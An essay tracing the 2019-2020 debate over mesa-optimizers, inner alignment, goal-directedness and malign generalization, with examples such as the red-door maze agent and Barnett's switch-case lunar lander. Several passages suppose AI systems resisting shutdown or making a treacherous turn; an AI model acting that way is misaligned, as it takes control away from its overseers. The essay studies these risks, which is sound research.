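# Loose goal-directedness in place of explicit mesa-optimization: a debate about inner alignment, 2019 to 2020

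## What the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer says

Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained AI model's own goal match the criterion by which training selected the model. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They warned that training might produce what they called a mesa-optimizer, a neural network that itself searches for good actions and ranks them by an objective stored inside it, and that this objective might differ from the one the developers used. Over the next year and a half, several researchers, including one of the paper's co-authors, argued that this account of the risk was too specific. They preferred to focus on any system that behaves as if it pursues the wrong goal, whatever happens inside it.

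### How a trained network could have a goal of its own

Developers train a machine learning system rather than writing its behavior by hand. They choose a network with many adjustable values, called parameters, and a numerical measure of performance. Then they run a procedure, usually gradient descent, that changes the parameters in small steps to improve the measure. The measure can be a loss, which counts errors, or, in reinforcement learning, the reward a system collects by acting in an environment. Hubinger and colleagues call the measure the base objective and the procedure the base optimizer.

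The base objective's only role is to shape the parameters. Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, emphasized this in his essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019). A reinforcement learning system doesn't use the reward to choose each action. The reward only comes in between actions, when the training procedure updates the policy (the rule that maps the system's observations to actions). So if the network has an aim, it must be encoded in the parameters, and we know only that it produced good scores in the situations that came up in training.

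Systems with different objectives can pass that test equally well. In one of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns on the lamp, and the base objective depends only on the lamp. A system whose objective is button presses and a system whose objective is lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward is a clue to the base objective, since the reward arrives with the light and not with the press, but training selects on outputs, which are the same for both systems.

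The paper's other illustration is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans mostly care about food, company, status and children, and some decide to have no children. As Mikulik puts it, humans are optimized for replication without optimizing for it. The paper offers evolution only as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and says in a footnote that the analogy will not survive intense scrutiny.

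For a network that really does optimize something, the authors write the situation as two nested maximizations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce. Training picks the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective $O_{\text{base}}$. "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes for simplicity that the trained model is a perfect optimizer, so the model picks the policy that scores best on its own objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The first expression does not contain $O_{\text{mesa}}$, so training can influence the model's objective only through the behavior that objective produces.

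### The definition, clause by clause

*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer found by a base optimizer, which here is the training procedure. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimizer sits one level below the base optimizer. If a trained network runs this kind of search algorithm, the mesa-optimizer is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

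The word "internally" rules out the bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, and someone searched through possible designs to arrive at it, but the cap itself runs no algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its input-output behavior. Two networks could therefore give the same output for every possible input even though only one of them is an optimizer.

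The definition is less strict about the search space, which can contain outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar". Gradient descent qualifies as an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and so does any planning program that compares possible plans. A lookup table does not qualify, because it stores a separate answer for each input and never compares options. A network that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a few simple rules would not qualify either.

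The system must also explicitly represent an objective function, which scores the options. A system's tendency to bring about some result does not show that it contains such a function. *Risks from Learned Optimization* does not specify what would make a representation explicit in a network whose contents are just parameters and activations, and critics challenged this requirement first.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives TreeQN as an example of a neural network that qualifies as an optimizer. TreeQN is a reinforcement learning agent that estimates the value of its actions by running a tree search over predicted future states. Its designers built the search in, but the paper suggests that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar algorithm without anyone intending it. The paper also counts humans as optimizers, at least in part. It excludes plants, because they carry out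 heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and it generally excludes image classifiers.

The bottle cap example comes from an earlier post by Daniel Filan, *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Internals are hard to inspect, but Filan had a practical reason for wanting a definition based on them. He wanted to be able to look at a program and tell whether it was doing optimization before running it. Definitions based on effects do not allow that, and he thought they also gave wrong answers. Under one such definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. By that definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle. One can reply that a bottle cap is more simply described as a rigid object, so Filan added the example of his liver. It is complicated,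 he would be dead and earning nothing without it, and hardly any change in what it does would make him richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Filan had no better definition to offer, and in a later review of the post he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed one.

The authors also had a reason to expect training to produce search in particular. Suppose an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a total budget $P$ of optimization to spend. It can spend $f(x)$ of this on building a model that does an amount $x$ of optimizing for itself in each situation, and put the rest into tuning the model's responses directly. The total optimization that each situation receives is then

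$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Direct tuning is spread across all $N$ situations, while the model's own search applies in full to whichever one it is facing. Increasing $x$ therefore improves performance as long as each added unit requires less than $N$ extra units of optimization from training, so more varied environments favor a larger $x$. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why they viewed tic-tac-toe and Go differently and why they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They also conceded that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, which, together with the opacity of neural networks, made it hard to check whether a given model was one.

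### What a system optimizes and what it appears to optimize

The paper separates two things that "the system's objective" could mean, and much of the later dispute is about which of them matters.

The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer's search actually uses. Finding it would require looking inside the system, if that is possible. The behavioral objective is what the system appears to optimize, judging from what it does. "Risks from Learned Optimization" defines this more precisely as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behavior.

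Only optimizers have a mesa-objective, but arguably every system, even a brick, has a behavioral objective, because one can always write down an objective that gives 1 if the action is the one the system in fact takes and 0 otherwise. The system maximizes this objective perfectly, but we learn nothing from that. Hubinger and colleagues expected behavioral objectives to be informative when the system runs a search, because a search that keeps selecting for the same thing should make behavior look like a coherent attempt to push the world in one direction.

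The paper's maze example shows how an agent could have a behavioral objective without having the same mesa-objective. The agent trains in mazes where it gets a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors are red. Then it goes into mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. If it walks to the red objects every time, its behavioral objective appears to be reaching red things. Whether that is also its mesa-objective depends on whether it compares possible routes or plans by a stored criterion of redness, and an observer can't tell this just by watching it walk.

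In the paper, inner alignment is the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of getting the base objective to match what the programmers wanted. A mesa-optimizer whose objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere is "pseudo-aligned". Taken literally, the definition of inner alignment implies that an agent that walks to red objects without any internal search has no inner alignment problem, because it has no mesa-objective. Most people who later used the term did not want it to exclude such agents.

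### Capabilities that carry over while the objective does not

Two months after the paper came out, Mikulik (2019) published *2-D Robustness*, which briefly described a framing that the authors had developed together but had not found a place for. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its situation no longer resembles its training. Mikulik proposed treating it as two quantities, roughly capabilities and alignment, instead of the usual one.

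In a maze with blue doors, the agent might twitch or walk into walls because its capabilities have failed to carry over. Or it might navigate each new maze skillfully and stop at a red object, because its capabilities have carried over but its objective has not. Both agents score badly on the base objective, and a one-dimensional measure could rate them the same. But Mikulik considered the second kind of failure more dangerous in general, because a capable enough system could, for example, get in the way of people trying to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, since for some systems we would prefer that the agent be totally confused in a new situation than that it competently pursue the wrong objective.

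Mikulik admitted that the two axes had no obvious measure yet. Comments under the post illustrate the difficulty. When an image classifier mislabels a picture of a panda, it is unclear whether it has lost the ability to classify pandas or never quite had that objective. Similarly, if a robot's planner is too weak for a new task and you assume that it planned perfectly, you will infer from its failures that it had a different objective from the one its designers specified. One commenter answered that people regularly tell incompetence from bad intent by using information beyond the behavior itself, and that researchers can run further experiments on a model to tell which explanation applies. That seems right to me in practice, but it means that the split rests on judgments about what a system is trying to do.

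### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of making such judgments in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which asks how you might predict a chess computer's moves. You could work from its physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but infeasible. You could work from its program, assuming that each part works as intended. Or you could work out the best move for a player with the computer's information and the goal of winning, and predict that move. In this last approach, called the intentional stance, you treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and goals in order to predict its behavior. The post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* quotes a later recipe for it: work out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

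For Dennett, adopting the intentional stance toward a chess computer is a pragmatic decision, not a claim that it really has beliefs and desires. The stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed for some end and the other ways of predicting its behavior are impractical. The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during the game and as a mechanism when it needs repair. Filan wanted a firmer definition, objecting that one of this sort stops working once you have the source code and can compute the behavior mechanically.

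Under the intentional stance, the agent that walks to red objects has the goal of reaching red things if assuming it has that goal predicts well where it will go next, even if nobody has found a search inside it. A commenter on Matthew Barnett's post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019) restated the whole risk as being that a system's capabilities might generalize while its objective, as defined by the intentional stance, does not.

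Doubts about the standard picture of goal-seeking AI predated the mesa-optimization paper. Rohin Shah published a series of posts on goal-directedness between December 2018 and January 2019, and in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) he argued that even a superintelligent system need not pursue a goal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged the weak point of their own account in a footnote. They were ultimately worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient.

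The danger of a system with the wrong goal may depend on whether it searches. A system that searches can work out a good action in a situation nobody prepared it for, whereas a collection of heuristics may stop working there, which is a less dangerous failure. But if heuristics can also lead an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal, then a definition based on search leaves out some of the systems people should worry about.

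## Why the definition seemed too narrow, and malign generalization as a wider one

Objections to the search-based definition came within weeks. In June 2019 the researcher Abram Demski complained that it left out systems that steer toward a result without comparing options. Rohin Shah doubted that a capable network would contain a separate objective at all. That December Matthew Barnett drew on doubts like these to propose describing the risk without mentioning search, as a trained system doing something worse in deployment than it would if it had simply broken.

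### Selection and control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had suggested measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. If $X$ is the set of possibilities, the amount of optimization in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{|X|}{|\{x \in X : x \text{ is at least as good as what the process reached}\}|}$$

A process that lands in the best sixteenth of $X$ has done four bits of optimization. Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that this formula covers two very different situations.

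His example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm. It constructs a candidate, such as one setting of a network's weights, gets a score for it, and then tries another. Only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering and flies only one path. It can't try a path and start over, and every correction changes what it can still reach.

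For simulated annealing, $X$ and the score are both part of the algorithm, so the formula has a definite answer. For the missile, somebody has to decide which unflown paths belong in $X$ and what the missile is aiming for, because it doesn't have to store its target anywhere. Demski still thought control was a meaningful concept, and he didn't want to reserve the word "optimization" for selection, as Hubinger and colleagues had done.

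Demski was happy to exclude bottle caps, but he thought the definition also excluded things that are much more like agents. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a larger thermostat-like system, with many sensors and responses, might not hold its target in any one place. Demski described plants as very complex thermostats. A guided missile may go further, though he wasn't sure how actual missiles work. It may keep a simple model of where its target is and compute its course from a formula. Such a missile reasons about an objective that it represents, but it still fails the definition because it never compares options. A chess program meets the definition because it examines many moves before playing one. Demski agreed that search was the best known way to build a powerful controller, but it seemed to him that things become "agent-like"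 before they use search.

The distinction affects what kind of failure to expect. Demski thought a controller without search could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. He warned that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident of this.

One of the paper's authors replied that he endorsed the post and explained why they had chosen selection. Given a very different input, a system that selects will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had "fairly low confidence" in this argument. He would have preferred a distinction based purely on behavior, since behavior does the damage, but the authors hadn't been able to find one. His biggest worry about whether concerns over mesa-optimizers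 were legitimate was that all these concepts were vague.

The two also disagreed a little about how much control can achieve without search. The co-author doubted that it could let a missile pick its own target and evade countermeasures. But he also mentioned AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, networks that played the video games StarCraft and Dota well with no search built in, though he didn't know whether they had learned to search internally. Demski worried that a missile-like controller might be simple enough for training to find, and that safety methods that deny a network the computing time for search would not prevent it.

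Demski ended up unsure whether he had found two kinds of system or two ways of analyzing one. For example, a chess program in a real game is a controller with one chance at each move, but it is selecting while it chooses the move. The co-author preferred the second reading and compared it to the paper's distinction between the mesa-objective, which describes the system as selecting, and the behavioral objective, which describes it as controlling.

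### Heuristics without a separate objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also published their paper as a series of five posts, and Shah raised his objections in the comments under the second, "Conditions for Mesa-Optimization". That post contains the argument that varied environments favor search, and another based on compression. Training tends to favor simple models. Turn-by-turn directions through a long maze are complicated, while a general algorithm for finding paths is short, so training might produce the general algorithm even if it uses only one maze. As practical evidence, they cited Go, chess and shogi, where the best systems combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search, which explores many possible continuations before each move. They thought an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well.

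Shah replied that search only carries over to new situations if the system can tell which options it has, what each would lead to and how good that would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, is unusual in having a perfect simulator, which the rules of the game provide. Dota and StarCraft offer nothing similar, and developers had succeeded at them without tree search. Shah also expected AlphaZero to remain very good without tree search during play. One of the paper's authors estimated that it would then play at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and suspected that the network was doing some search of its own. Shah thought that with enough capacity and training, a large bundle of learned heuristics could reach any level of performance, and that making a network larger might reduce the amount of search it does.

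Another commenter found a task where this fails. On each turn, a player adds the letter A or B to a string, and the game replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled value with no usable relation to what went in. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit is 1. Nobody can develop a feel for good moves in this game, so the only apparent way to play well is to try the possible sequences. Shah conceded the example and restricted his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he admitted he couldn't define. Later in the thread he was less sure that the example worked, since a network can in principle memorize the whole table of answers.

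A more technical objection concerned the paper's toy model, in which extra search pays off while the training needed to add another unit of it, $f'(x)$, is less than the number $N$ of kinds of situation. The authors had assumed that $f'(x)$ doesn't depend on $N$, since optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same everywhere. A commenter called this false, because many hard computational problems become easy only when they have a particular structure, so an efficient searcher needs knowledge of its domain, which it has to get from training. If the training needed rises in proportion to the number of situations, so that $f'(x) = cN$, the condition becomes $c < 1$ and variety no longer favors search. The authors agreed that the amount would vary, but claimed that it is *relatively* independent of the environment.

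Most relevant to the definition, Shah found it plausible that training would produce systems that could apply broad capabilities in fairly new domains but wouldn't divide into "two clean parts", an objective and the capabilities that serve it. In a new situation, such a system would have no single obvious mesa-objective. He gave the example of a person who wants to start a family, then decides that public service is more fulfilling. It isn't clear that one fixed objective lay behind both choices. Shah said such systems might be more dangerous than the paper's mesa-optimizers, because their objectives can change, or they might be safer.

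A commenter suggested that if a clean division didn't reduce performance, developers could try to force networks into that form and then inspect the objective. Shah answered that the messy form was probably more efficient, though he wasn't sure. Later writers shared his suspicion. In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) argued that current networks probably do some mesa-optimization already, and that anyone looking for it should expect a messy stack of heuristics combined with search, spread across the network.

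### Barnett's two counterexamples

Barnett's post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* came out in December 2019. Its first argument is that humans are not mesa-optimizers by the paper's definition, because most of their optimizing is implicit, even though they are supposed to be the standard example. Barnett completed the argument in the comments by adding that humans are dangerous, so a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer.

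Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was unconvinced. He thought the 9/11 attackers must have searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an objective, and he asked for examples of humans who had been highly dangerous without doing this.

Barnett accepted that some deliberation is explicit search, such as listing every available action in a spreadsheet with its cost and choosing the cheapest, and that terrorist organizations may do a lot of planning of that sort. But he said he had been talking about typical human action, such as walking around, looking for food or working at a job. He argued that people usually consider three or four alternatives at most when they make a decision, so heuristics have already ruled out most options before any comparison starts. He also saw little reason to think that the final comparison uses an explicit objective. In his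 view, people look like optimizers from outside because we don't yet have a better model of what the brain is doing.

Dai then asked what "explicit" meant. Perhaps the brain's objective is stored in the connections of some neural network, and it would be odd if only a formula written in symbols counted. Barnett answered that information is explicit if you can extract it easily, and he predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. This is a reasonable reading of the word, but it would make whether a system is an optimizer depend partly on how good our tools for interpreting it are, when Hubinger and colleagues had meant it to depend on the algorithm alone.

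Another commenter used a story about a prison to show a gap in the human argument. Alice thinks about escape all day. Carol reads and socializes, and would walk out only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends one hour working on his escape. Bob's psychology is closer to Carol's, but the prison's architect should group him with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Against Carol the layers fail independently, so her probability of escaping is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. That calculation doesn't hold for Bob, because even with only an hour a day to plan, he will look for a moment when all five layers fail together.

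So Barnett could be right that humans rarely search and still be wrong that search has little to do with human danger. The paper's definition doesn't require any minimum share of behavior to come from search. Dai asked about highly dangerous humans who had done no explicit planning, and no one replied with an example.

Shah responded to the prison story by saying that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition, but that proposed solutions often do. Someone who accepts the definition might develop tools to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check that it is the right one. Shah didn't expect this to work on a system like Bob. Others, by contrast, thought that if the dangerous models all do some kind of internal search, as an early reply to Barnett suggested, researchers might be able to separate a model into pieces and study them one at a time, which would make inner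 alignment easier.

Barnett's second counterexample, which doesn't depend on any view about the brain, uses a maze environment he had designed earlier. An agent in the maze gets reward for opening chests and needs keys to open them. When keys are scarce, heading for the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. Barnett imagined training a small feedforward network in such mazes. A feedforward network passes information from input to output once, without looping. Researchers later ran training experiments of this kind. The network might only be following a rule to move toward a key if one is in view and otherwise follow the wall, but an observer would naturally say that the agent wants keys and is planning how to get them.

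Barnett noted that the only selection in such a network comes at the very end, when it takes the highest of its output values. The definition allows the search space to consist of outputs, but "Risks from Learned Optimization" doesn't seem to count this step as search. It says that a DQN agent, which scores each available action and takes the best, would plausibly have to *learn* something like tree search to play chess well, and would become a mesa-optimizer by doing so.

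The maze example therefore supports Barnett's argument by showing that a network with no search in the paper's sense can competently pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. It doesn't show whether such a network would be dangerous, because gathering too many keys is harmless.

In the Alignment Newsletter, his digest of research, Shah strongly agreed with the post. He noted that Barnett had written it right after the two of them talked, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the paper's sense, and hoped future research wouldn't specialize in agents that search explicitly.

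### Malign generalization

Barnett proposed talking about malign generalization instead. A system generalizes malignly if developers train it on one objective and in deployment it causes an outcome so bad that they would have preferred the system to fail completely. He credited the term to Hjalmar Wijk, and a commenter pointed out that Wijk had taken it from a post by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and used it slightly differently.

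The comparison with complete failure is what separates this from ordinary poor performance. Write $V$ for how good an outcome is by the developers' own lights. Malign generalization means

$$V(\text{what the system does}) < V(\text{the system fails completely})$$

Barnett said this framing preserved Mikulik's separation of capabilities from alignment. The definition is easy to apply after the fact and requires no theory about what is inside the system, which Barnett considered an advantage while such theories remained poor. If the theory of internal objectives is wrong, researchers who rely on it will look for an objective that isn't there. Barnett wrote that mesa-optimizers could still be a natural class of systems prone to malign generalization, but he saw no reason to assume they would be the main real-world examples.

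Taken literally, though, the definition covers more than its users had in mind. A medical program that garbled its inputs in a new hospital and recommended lethal doses at random would meet the definition, because switching it off would have been better. Yet none of its capabilities would have carried over, and its behavior would show no consistent aim. Shah's newsletter summary was narrower than Barnett's wording, describing malign generalization as the problem that arises when capabilities generalize and the objective does not. That excludes the random doses but brings back the idea of an objective.

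### The switch-case agent

Dai had asked for a realistic scenario of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett initially gave himself a 50% chance of writing one up, then published one in January 2020. It describes what he called a switch-case agent, after the programming construct that picks one of several instructions depending on a condition. The agent repeatedly observes the world, determines which of a fixed list of situations it is in, and carries out the actions stored for that situation.

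His illustration uses the lunar lander from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated test environments. The agent gets reward for setting a spacecraft down on a landing pad. What actually makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but in Barnett's modified version every pad in training is also painted red. The agent might learn something like this:

```
repeat:
    look at the ground
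    if the red patch is on the left:    left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
    if the red patch is on the right:   left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
    if the red patch is straight below: left thruster 35%, right thruster 35%
```

In training, these rules land the craft on the pad. If the pad is blue in deployment and a nearby crater is red, the agent guides itself competently into the crater. The program never generates or scores alternatives.

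Barnett acknowledged that "catastrophic" was a strong word for a craft that lands safely in the wrong place. He suggested imagining instead a lunar vehicle that drives off into the crater when it could have sat still and waited for instructions. That version fits his definition better, because the developers would have preferred the complete failure of standing still. Both versions were thought experiments.

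Barnett described the lander as mistaken about where the pad was, then qualified that description. The program located the red ground correctly, and we can equally well say it has a goal that conflicts with ours. The choice of description matters in practice because a system that is merely mistaken should improve as it learns more about its surroundings, but better information about where the red ground is won't help this one. A commenter thought that if both descriptions fit so well, perhaps the agent didn't really have mistakes or goals and people were reading them into it, though he had no better description to offer.

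A program with three rules is not much of a threat, so Barnett had to argue that the design could scale. He imagined the same outer loop calling on a vast library of subroutines that could, for example, prove a given theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental barrier to such an agent becoming highly competent, and its outer loop could still misjudge which situation it was in, as the lander does.

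### Piecewise objectives and borrowed search

Evan Hubinger, the first-named author of the mesa-optimization paper, made two separate replies. He first said that Barnett was describing ordinary optimization with an objective that a switch statement determines. Objectives don't have to be smooth or uniform. An agent can pursue one thing under one condition and something else under another:

$$U(s,a) = \begin{cases} U_1(s,a) & \text{in situation } 1 \\ U_2(s,a) & \text{in situation } 2 \end{cases}$$

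Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ is an action and $U$ is the agent's score for taking it. Hubinger considered such piecewise objectives natural. He also expected them to be easy to find with interpretability tools, because a switch statement isn't complicated.

Barnett answered with the example of a person who follows the instruction to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. You could say this person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it seems more natural to say that they are following a conditional rule. You could also describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever its source code makes it output, but that objective adds no information beyond what is already in the code.

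Which of them is right depends on what $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain. Becoming a doctor is an outcome, and someone who aims at it has to work out steps that weren't in the instruction. Hubinger's description fits that case quite well. The lander's rules only list thruster settings. They count as an objective only by the trivial method that assigns an objective to anything, even a brick. Suppose a ridge stands between the lander and the red ground. An agent that scored possible flight paths by how close they ended to something red could find a way over, but the lander would fly into the ridge because its rules don't cover ridges.

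The ridge also supports Hubinger's other reply. He granted that in simple lander or maze tasks, an agent's capabilities can generalize even when its objective doesn't. But he thought, though he remained "pretty uncertain", that a system would need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search if bundles of heuristics worked as well in complicated environments. Nobody in the exchange had evidence from a large trained network. Shah broadly agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could run on heuristics, and observed that people with other intuitions hadn't found the example convincing.

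Some readers saw Barnett's subroutines as a concession. One objected that computing the fastest route to Paris surely involves search, and that if the agent gets its competence that way, it isn't an example of danger without search. The objector wrote a parody of the design, in which an agent cries when in pain, grins at attractive mates, and in every other situation searches for the action that will yield the most grandchildren. The first two rules hardly stop it from being an optimizer.

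Barnett replied that his agent does search, but that the search isn't what has gone wrong. The objector, who had thought he meant agents with no internal search at all, then withdrew the objection. The route-finder's objective is short travel time, which is what its designers wanted. But if the outer loop calls it at the wrong moment, the agent will travel efficiently to a place where it should not go. Checking the objective of every search in the system would not reveal the problem.

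In the parody, by contrast, the search covers the agent's whole life and the search's objective is the one that matters, so checking it would catch the problem. How much Barnett's example shows about powerful systems depends on which of these designs they resemble. On interpretability, Barnett replied to Hubinger that the conditions might be deeply nested and repeat inside a more complicated loop, in which case a tool that assumes one well-defined objective would fail. Hubinger thought a fixed set of conditions would stay readable, but he was concerned about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization, possibly many layers deep. He said that humans seem to work that way and that AI systems might too. This is close to Shah's worry from June, except that Hubinger still expected the robust capabilities to come from search.

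Replying to Barnett's December post, one of the paper's co-authors agreed with most of the proposal, including that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific. But he thought malign generalization was an inadequate replacement because it doesn't refer to goals. For example, "worse than complete failure" correctly describes the lander's trip into the crater, but to predict where it will go next time, you have to know that it heads for red ground.

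## Goals without a commitment to internal search

In the comments under *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Shah and Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, worked out a position between Barnett's and the paper's. Their position describes the risk in terms of a system's goals but leaves open how the system pursues them.

### Three levels of one worry

Shah had argued that if the paper's definition doesn't fit humans, mesa-optimization can't be the right view, and people should fall back on malign generalization until someone finds a better one. When Mikulik asked what falling back would involve, Shah distinguished three levels:

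- Most general: the trained system generalizes in some arbitrary harmful way.
- Middle: it generalizes harmfully in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, and its goal, as the intentional stance would identify it, differs from the base objective.
- Most specific: it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes.

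The medical program that recommends random lethal doses in a new hospital fits only the most general level, because no goal would help you predict its next prescription. Barnett's lunar lander fits the middle level, because you can predict its flight by assuming its goal is to reach red ground. A lander that used a stored measure of redness to compare possible flight paths would fit the most specific level, though over open ground it might fly the same route as Barnett's.

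Shah worried about the middle level. It seemed to him that most readers of the mesa-optimization paper came to worry about the most specific level, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the middle one instead. Ideally they would also test against the most general level, but he expected proposals to fail there and didn't think that failure had to disqualify them. If people were going to pick the wrong level by accident, he preferred the most general one.

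He didn't explain why, but the levels are roughly nested. A method that handles every system with a wrong goal should also handle the ones that search, but one designed for systems that search may not work on the others. Someone who aims too narrowly could declare a system safe because a check found no stored objective.

The middle level depends on what we gain by calling a system goal-directed. Shah had addressed this in an earlier post, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which compares two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax, a method that works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other looks up each move in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone. Only the minimax program looks as if it is trying to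 win. Shah suggested that following the stored moves may be too strange and complicated to count as the table's goal. He concluded that we attribute goals to agents to predict what they will do in new circumstances. The argument for AI risk relies on such predictions, for example that an AI system will stop people from turning it off because it could not achieve its goal while off.

The example assumes that the minimax program has been given the new rule. If its scoring function still rewarded three in a row, it would pursue three in a row just as skillfully and lose, which is the kind of failure that worried Shah. But the program that generalizes well is also the one that searches, so the example doesn't show that a system can reach the middle level without search. Barnett's key collector and lander are better evidence that it can, although they are much less capable.

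### The two claims in "mesa-optimization"

Mikulik replied that he and Shah basically agreed. He admitted that by "mesa-optimizer" he usually meant the middle picture, though it didn't strictly fit the term. In his view, mesa-optimization combined two claims. The first, Optimisers, is that agents are well described as optimizers, and he was happy to drop it. The second, Mesa≠Base, is that however agents are best described, their own goals are in general distinct from the reward. He considered this the primary claim and wanted to keep it.

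Mesa≠Base explains why a result can be very bad, while the definition of malign generalization requires only that the result be worse than complete failure. If a system's goal can differ from the reward to any degree, and the system pursues its goal competently, the result can be arbitrarily bad as measured by the reward. Mesa≠Base also applies to humans, Barnett's counterexample to the paper's definition, because people want things other than passing on their genes whether or not their brains run a search.

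Mikulik considered the objection that, without a good model of goal-directedness, Mesa≠Base treats goals as more real than we have grounds for. He answered that anyone who finds talk of goals meaningful only has to distinguish a system's goal from the criterion that selected the system. He found it hard to imagine a view that wouldn't allow this, and noted that even the intentional stance does. I think he was right, but this only shows that the distinction makes sense. Experiments are needed to find out whether goals and selection criteria differ in trained networks, and whether the resulting goals are consistent enough for us to predict anything from them.

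Barnett defended falling back on malign generalization because it assumes no theory of what is inside a system. Mikulik accepted the general principle, but he thought that talk of goals, unlike talk of optimization, did not assume too much theory, even though nobody had yet characterized goals precisely. He wanted people to think about the risk in terms of both goals and what they could observe.

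He also had a practical reason. He suspected that solutions to inner alignment would come from an opinionated view of how agents are structured, along with an explanation of why real agents have that structure and how developers could exploit it. He wasn't sure that mesa-optimization was the right view, but he expected the right one to be related to goal-directedness. The concept of malign generalization identifies outcomes to avoid, but it offers little guidance on how to avoid them beyond testing the system in more situations.

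Mikulik's separation of the two claims also affected what an experiment could show. Commenting on a proposed demonstration with keys and boxes in a maze, he said an agent that kept collecting keys would be a good example of an inner alignment failure but not necessarily of a mesa-optimizer, because its policy might be too simple. He still wanted someone to build the demonstration so that people would have "a concrete agent to disagree about".

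He wanted a term for Mesa≠Base alone. "Inner alignment" came close, and he also tried "inner alignment gap" and "inner objective gap", while Shah was content with "inner alignment". The term was still ambiguous in 2021. On the podcast AXRP that year, Hubinger still explained inner alignment in terms of the objective that a model actually tries to follow internally. Shah described two interpretations then in use. One concerned the objective of an internal optimization process, and the other, which Shah strongly preferred, concerned systems that stay competent in new situations but no longer aim at what we want.

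### Redefining "optimizer"

As a simpler repair, Barnett suggested keeping the term "mesa-optimizer" but redefining it to cover any network that we interpret as having goals, whether or not it searches. Mesa≠Base would then follow immediately, and all the usual arguments about the risks of mesa-optimizers would still apply.

He had already given two reasons for modeling something as an optimizer. We might know that it searches through strategies and picks the one that ranks highest on an explicit objective. Or we might not know how it works, and assuming that it pursues a goal might be the best model we have. His redefinition makes the second reason sufficient.

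Mikulik agreed that it was easy to define goals without search, but he had wanted a term for the gap between a system's goal and its selection criterion that took no view on what goals are. He also thought that the intentional stance leaves something out, because neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals, and people experience their own motivations directly. Barnett agreed. He said that for future systems prone to malign generalization, we would want a model of how goals figure in their architecture, because it could help us align them. Until such systems or models existed, he thought people should work abstractly and ignore internal structure.

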